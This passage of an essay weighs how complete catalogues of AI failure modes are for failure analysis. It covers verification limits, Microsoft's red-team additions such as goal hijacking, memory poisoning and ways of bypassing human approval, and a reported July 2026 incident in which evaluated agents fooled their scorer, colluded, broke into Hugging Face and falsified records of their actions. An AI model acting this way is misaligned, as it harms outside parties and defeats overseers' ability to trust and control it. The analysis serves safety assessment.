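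The analyst can add a catch-all row, "any other unacceptable behaviour". It contains everything in U that the other rows leave out, so the list is complete by definition. In the first worksheet for the database agent, this row would contain WD, but it would not prompt anyone to test an agent that waits before deleting. The analyst also could not name a cause, a control or a way to detect the failure.

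People also tend to underestimate the probability of failures in a catch-all row. *Fault trees: sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (1978) reports experiments in which people were "quite insensitive" to what a fault tree had left out. When somebody removes branches from a tree, people should move the missing probability to the branch for all other causes, but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that they move only part of it. If analysts treat worksheets the same way, their occurrence scores for catch-all rows will be too low.

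A company could instead count the incidents that match no named row. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, takes a comparable approach in its guidance on risk assessment, which treats "completeness uncertainty" as a separate type of uncertainty and recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action. In a draft of the guidance, the NRC explains that this uncertainty includes phenomena that nobody has recognised. A catch-all row used this way makes someone responsible for watching for unlisted failures, but it does not help the analyst predict them.

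### Rice's theorem

Some recent papers make the stronger claim that no general method can verify alignment, even if somebody has defined it. They rely largely on Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

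The database agent can illustrate the proof. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P first and, if P finishes, deletes the database without copying it. The agent is unsafe exactly when P finishes. A checker that could judge every agent could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so no such checker exists.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that somebody has already supplied a "judge", a program that marks each output as acceptable or unacceptable. This means they start with U, so their result cannot show that a list fails to cover it. Whether a list covers U and whether a program can check an agent against U are separate questions, which can have different answers. The row "deletes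 the database before copying it" is complete, although no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will do that. The analyst's first worksheet missed one behaviour of an agent with only nine, although anyone can check such an agent.

The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary finished models. In their simplest design, a judge examines each output, and a filter replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. For the database, the filter would refuse to delete anything until a copy exists. This protects the data from any agent without requiring an analysis of the agent. The coding agent is a harder case because no available judge can always tell whether a bug is really fixed. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining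 the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

### How hard is it to check a fixed network?

For a fixed network that reads inputs of limited length, the obstacle is computing time rather than undecidability. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and a computer could in principle try them all. With 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

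Cleverer methods examine the network's structure. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once we know which units output zero, the remaining calculation is linear, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states a general form of the theorem that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given input is bad, but nobody knows a method that finds a bad input quickly in every case, or has proved that no such method exists.

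The difficulty extends beyond large networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in earlier proofs and shows that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks with many layers of only four units each. These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to check.

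Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be even harder to check if their inputs have no length limit. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers that accept or reject each text. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. The shortest accepted text can be so long that trying every text of realistic length would find nothing. If "accept" stood for "misbehave", such a transformer would be safe in any product that limited its input to realistic lengths.

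Agarwal describes the practical choice as a trilemma. A verification method can be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it approves every aligned system and covers all inputs) or fast. It can have any two of these properties, but not all three. In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast and sound method could certify up to 49% of the region, but returned no verdict when Agarwal asked about 64% or more.

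The trilemma assumes an unbounded range of inputs, which Agarwal presents as a choice about what to verify. An early version of the paper also assumed that two networks could give identical outputs for every input and still differ in alignment. That conflicts with the paper's requirement that alignment depend only on what a system computes. A later version bases the result on two barriers instead of three.

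### Agents with memory and tools

Undecidability returns when a model can write unlimited notes and read them again. Schuurmans (2023) explains in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model with a limited input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. With an external memory and no change to its weights, Google's Flan-U-PaLM could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports the same result without an external memory, by letting a model generate text without limit.

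The coding agent is closer to these systems than to a fixed network, because it can save files, run programs and use the results in its next step. A company can make the problem finite again by limiting the agent's storage and stopping it after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues recommend such a limit but caution that a finite problem may still be too large to solve in practice. One megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, and they suggest aiming for closer to 2^80.

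Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that limits of this kind make a property decidable only for one fixed system. No algorithm can certify a property for all finite systems at once, and an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. The argument assumes a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit, so it matters little to a company assessing one version of a coding agent. It matters more if the agent can retrain itself, because the company could not rely on an algorithm to show that every future version will still be safe. Even then, the company might be able to prove that a particular change is safe before allowing it.

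### No list in engineering is provably complete

Defenders of the substitution can reply that this standard is unfair. Nobody has proved that a handbook of hardware failure modes is complete, and NASA's engineers overlooked the sticking autopilot button through years of flights. Nuclear regulators accept completeness uncertainty and manage it. On this argument, a catalogue of AI failures deserves the same treatment.

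The reply is a good reason not to reject a catalogue merely because it lacks a proof. But the relay's four rows are provably complete for a stated function, and nobody has shown that a catalogue is complete for anything. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, developers support a claim of completeness by understanding "all ways" in which a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazardous event. Copying in a catalogue cannot support that claim, although a developer can claim to have considered each entry, as proposed in view four. A developer that has defined a set of unacceptable behaviours can also claim, and prove, that the rows cover this set.

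Testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unacceptable behaviour without a complete list. Suppose reviewers examine everything the coding agent did on 300 randomly chosen tasks and find nothing unacceptable. If 1% of tasks involved unacceptable behaviour, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company could therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for tasks of this kind. The claim includes behaviours that no row describes, provided that the reviewers would recognise them. At 1,000 reports a month, however, it still allows for nearly ten unacceptable results a month, which is far too many if one of them could be a catastrophe. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves that limited samples from a large range of tasks systematically under-cover rare states with high losses, and recommends concentrating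 on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering all situations evenly.

Agarwal wants every safety claim to specify the inputs it covers, the standard of acceptable behaviour, the permitted error and what it excludes. These details also let others challenge the claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, and describes the 0.1% of cases that a model fails as more informative than a score of 99.9%. If the database owner has written down that deleting without a copy is unacceptable, one run of WD refutes the claim that the first worksheet was complete. Without a written definition, the developer could reply that waiting and then deleting was never on the list of things the agent must not do.

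## How much have the existing lists missed?

Microsoft and MIT have both revised their catalogues, and the changes give some idea of what the earlier versions left out.

### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft's taxonomy for AI agents had 27 failure modes when it appeared in April 2025. The company added seven categories in June 2026, after its red team had spent about a year attacking agents already in use. Microsoft reports that the results confirmed some of the original predictions, disproved others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated.

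Bryan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that instructions hidden in outside data might be the most significant failure mode for agents. The red team found that such instructions were the most reliable way to begin an attack, and often used them to poison an agent's memory. It most consistently exploited ways to bypass human approval, a failure that was also on the 2025 list. Sometimes it tired people out with repeated requests, and sometimes it divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft didn't identify in its announcement which predictions failed, so readers can't calculate the 2025 list's success rate.

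The right-hand column below combines Microsoft's explanations with a comparison of the definitions.

| Category added in 2026 | What happens | Relation to the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool from another supplier contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | New route; the list already had compromised functions |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task give the agent a different goal | Separated from "agent compromise" |
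| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check | Close to impersonation and incorrect permissions |
| Visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent | No meaningful precedent |
| Session context contamination | Data from early in a session biases the agent's later steps | Close to memory poisoning, but within one session |
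| Plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Updates "function compromise" |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals how its tools, memory or approval step work | Known from chatbots, but more useful to attackers of agents |

The number of these that the first version "missed" depends on how broadly one reads its rows. It clearly omitted visual attacks. Goal hijacking is mostly a subdivision of an existing row, and an analyst using the 2025 list could have thought of it under "agent compromise".

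Some of the gaps also opened after publication. Three of Microsoft's four reasons for the revision are changes in the technology: open-source agent frameworks spread quickly, a protocol for connecting models to tools became standard, and agents that operate a computer screen moved from research into products. One of the frameworks, OpenClaw, did not exist until January 2026, and an audit shortly after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities. Bryan and colleagues could not have examined OpenClaw, although they could have predicted that people would attack software like it.

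The revision is less informative about alignment. All seven additions describe attacks or information that helps an attacker, as one would expect from a red team. A year of red teaming is therefore weak evidence about specification gaming, which can happen without an attacker.

Some of the seven had already appeared elsewhere. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025, six months before Microsoft's revision. More than 100 people contributed to it, according to OWASP (2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the list, which includes goal hijacking, supply chain vulnerabilities, and a single row for poisoned memory and context. An analyst who had checked both lists in early 2026 would therefore have missed fewer of the seven than one who relied on Microsoft's alone.

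### MIT's repository has more than doubled, with one new subdomain

The growth of the MIT AI Risk Repository looks very different if you count risks than if you count subdomains. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports 777 risks in the first release, and the other totals below come from later publications.

| Version | Frameworks | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
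| December 2024 | 56 | More than 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| Published March 2026 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

(The update notes also give rounded figures for each set of additions, but these add up to about 1,870, so the published totals are a better guide.)

The one new subdomain is multi-agent risks, which the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* links to recent research on how agents interact. The rest of the new material fit into the other 23 subdomains. On an optimistic reading, the first version had already found nearly all the broad kinds of AI risk. The total of 1,725 does not contradict this, because the repository counts a risk again when another source describes it. One detailed source can also add many entries. A taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, added in December 2024, has more than 300 categories and could account for much of that update's growth.

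However, the number of subdomains is weak evidence of completeness, because the compilers can usually fit a new entry into an existing subdomain. For example, *Repository Updates* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2024) describes the addition of a framework on how AI could harm animals. The number of subdomains stayed at 23, even though none of their short descriptions mentions animals. The team called a major revision, which might add or remove categories, a "stretch goal" for 2025, so the count depends partly on how much time the team had for restructuring.

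Coverage by individual sources is more informative. In the version with 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues found that the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, by Gabriel and colleagues (2024), mentioned 19. Many of the sources weren't meant to cover everything, so a missing subdomain is not always an oversight, but if an analyst copies a single list into a worksheet, the worksheet will lack the same subdomains either way.

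Using several sources helps with commonly covered risks. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" appears in 48% of the documents, so an analyst who picked three at random would have only a 14% chance of missing it. Multi-agent risks appear in 5%, or about three documents, so the same analyst would have an 87% chance of missing them.

### Can statistics estimate what is missing?

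Revisions to the lists show only the gaps that someone has since filled. Two of the statistical methods for estimating how many failures remain undiscovered look well suited to these lists.

Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses a log of events. Suppose a company has logged 100 failures of its coding agent and sorted them into types. Some types have occurred many times, and 18 have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

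P(new type) ≈ f₁ / N = 18 / 100 = 18%

where

- f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the log;
- N is the number of failures in the log.

This works because each failure in the log can be treated as the new one and compared with the other 99. In 18 cases, none of the other 99 is of the same type. If the agent and its work stay the same, the next failure should be of a new type about as often. The company should therefore expect about seven of the next 40 failures, or slightly fewer, to be of types it has not seen.

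The estimate does not show how many types remain or how harmful they are. It also requires a record of repeated failures, which the catalogues lack. Krakovna's list generally has one entry per case, so if every case counted as a type, the formula would give a 100% chance of a new type. For the MIT repository, the formula would estimate the chance that the next published risk is new, which is little help in predicting whether the next failure will be new.

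Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two lists instead. Suppose two teams analyse the same agent separately. One lists 27 failures, the other lists 24, and 9 failures are on both lists. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 27 × 24 / 9 = 72

where

- n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists;
- m is the number of failures that they share.

The team that listed 24 failures found 9 of the other team's 27, or a third. If its 24 are also a third of all failures, the total is 72. The two lists together contain 27 + 24 − 9 = 42 different failures, so about 30 would be on neither.

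This reasoning fails if one team has read the other's list. Suppose the team with 24 failures had replaced six that only it had found with six it had missed from the other team's list. The overlap would rise to 15, and the estimated total would fall to 27 × 24 / 15, or about 43. Together the lists would contain 36 different failures instead of 42, but only about seven would seem to be missing instead of 30.

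Compilers of AI catalogues borrow from one another, as Siva Kumar and colleagues did from Krakovna. Slattery and colleagues adapted both of their classifications from earlier ones, and their citation search favoured documents whose authors had read each other's work. Members of Microsoft's red team reviewed the OWASP list before its release, and Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, sat on its expert review board. Borrowing is a sensible way to make a good list, but it makes the overlap between lists useless for this calculation. A similar problem would arise even without borrowing, because everyone lists the well-known failures and few people list the obscure ones.

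Other differences can raise the estimate. A security team and an alignment team may share few entries because they looked for different things, and the formula would then give a high estimate of undiscovered failures. The estimate also depends on which entries someone decides are the same. If "goal hijacking" and "agent compromise" count as one failure, the overlap grows and the estimated total falls.

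Both methods assume that the total number of failure modes stays fixed during the count, but new technology can add to it. Before agents could operate a screen, no log could contain a case of an agent following instructions hidden in an image on that screen. An estimate of 18% from a log from that time would have been too low as soon as the new agents arrived. Microsoft expects further additions to its taxonomy as agents keep memories across many sessions, create other agents and act in the physical world.

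The company with the coding agent could still benefit from Good–Turing if it uses its own log and starts a new one whenever it changes the model or gives the agent new tools. The 18% would then be a reasonable warning about next month's work, but not an estimate of what the published catalogues have missed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 allows a rougher test. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. The following account comes from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

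The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that this was outside their task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained altered results, and all the alterations appeared to be small tests.

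These figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the analysis. The investigators describe these agents as often unreliable.

The table below compares the main elements of the incident with rows from lists published before July 2026. The matches are interpretations made in hindsight, and neither the investigators nor the compilers of the lists proposed them.

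| Element of the incident | Closest earlier row | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to fool the scorer | Siva Kumar and colleagues: reward hacking | Names the behaviour; Krakovna's list has many similar cases |
| Isolated agents reach one another | Bryan and colleagues: insufficient isolation | Names the fault, but the example depends on an attacker |
| Hundreds of agents cooperate in cheating | Slattery and colleagues: multi-agent risks (7.6) | Mentions collusion as one of several problems |
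| Agents attack another company | OWASP: rogue agents | Covers any harmful behaviour beyond the intended scope |
| Agents falsify records of their actions | Slattery and colleagues: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values (7.1) | Mentions deception, but not records |

The lists cover every element at the broadest level, but only the rows on reward hacking and isolation are specific enough that OpenAI could have used them to decide what to test. "Harmful behaviour beyond the intended scope", for example, would match almost any incident involving an agent. The repository's individual entries are more detailed than its subdomains, so they may include closer matches for some of the other elements.

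"Insufficient isolation" could have been the most useful row. Bryan and colleagues define it as an agent interacting with systems, users or components outside its intended scope. An analyst who had read this definition could have listed every service the agents shared and asked of each whether one agent could use it to leave information for another. This is ordinary FMEA work, with the shared service as the item and "passes messages between agents" as the failure mode. The analyst could also have derived that failure mode from the service's function, without a catalogue.

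The cyberattack only partly fits the lists. The MIT repository's subdomain for cyberattacks (4.2) is in the malicious actors domain and covers people who use AI to do harm, but no person had asked for this attack. The subdomain on dangerous capabilities (7.2) does allow for a misaligned AI system with hacking skills, but it lists hacking alongside persuasion, weapons development and several other abilities.

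Microsoft's seven additions were only about a month old at the time, and none clearly describes the incident. Goal hijacking comes closest, because agents persuaded others to take on new work. But in goal hijacking, an adversary redirects an agent without the agent noticing, and many of these agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

A worksheet with all five rows might also have failed to show how serious they would be in combination. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and the shared service let them cheat together. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. An analyst who scored each row separately, as an FMEA normally requires, could have given them all modest scores.

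### How much does an ordinary FMEA miss?

Ordinary FMEA teams miss a lot too, so it would be unfair to compare these lists with a perfect analysis. Some of the best evidence of what teams miss comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare a worksheet with reports of what went wrong before or after it was written.

In 2009, two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English health trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They agreed on the five main steps in the process, but of the 50 possible failures each team listed, only 17 were common to both. Their scores also differed so much that they would have set different priorities.

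Capture–recapture suits these two worksheets better than the AI catalogues, because the teams worked separately on the same process. Each team listed 50 failures and 17 appeared on both lists, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The two worksheets together contain 83, or 56%, which would leave about 64 that neither team listed.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the worksheets against the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. That is close to 56%, but the agreement may be luck, because with so few incidents the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 79%. Staff also do not report every incident.

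Seven of the nine unlisted incidents were omitted doses, the most common type in the reports. The other two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route. An omitted dose is one of the simplest ways the step "give the patient the drug" can fail, and the Department of Defense's prompt "failing to operate on time" might have suggested it. Neither worksheet listed it, even though the process was familiar. A consultant who reviewed the results noticed other omissions, including checks for allergies and records of the patient's weight and age.

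The teams' scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams usually scored severity between five and seven out of ten, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. The difference may arise partly because FMEA teams imagine the worst result, while incident reports describe the actual one.

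Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. In one of their examples, a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection has a risk priority number of 192, the same as a failure scored 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to each severity score raises the numbers to 256 and 216, so the less severe failure now ranks higher. Worksheets for AI systems have the same problem wherever their failure modes come from.

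FMEAs in radiotherapy have similar gaps. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* compared an FMEA of lung treatment at a British centre with 38 incidents, and found that the analysis had missed 13 of them, or 34%. The paper describes this result as comparable to that of an earlier validation by Yang and colleagues. To address such gaps, *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* tested a reporting system linked to the FMEA database, so that staff could use incidents to correct the worksheet.

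An AI catalogue that missed a third of later incidents would therefore be doing about as well as these hospital teams. But a row that a hospital adds for omitted doses will still apply next year, because giving an injection will be much the same. A list of failures for AI agents can fall behind within months, as Microsoft's did when agents began to operate screens.

The Hugging Face incident cannot supply a comparable percentage, because it is a single, unusually conspicuous event. A proper test would compare a catalogue as it stood on a certain date with a random sample of later incidents. Reviewers would decide in advance how specific a match must be, then count the incidents that no row describes. The AI Incident Database, which has more than 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, could supply the sample. The matching rule would matter as much as the sample, because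 very few incidents would probably go unmatched if the catalogue's broadest categories counted as matches.
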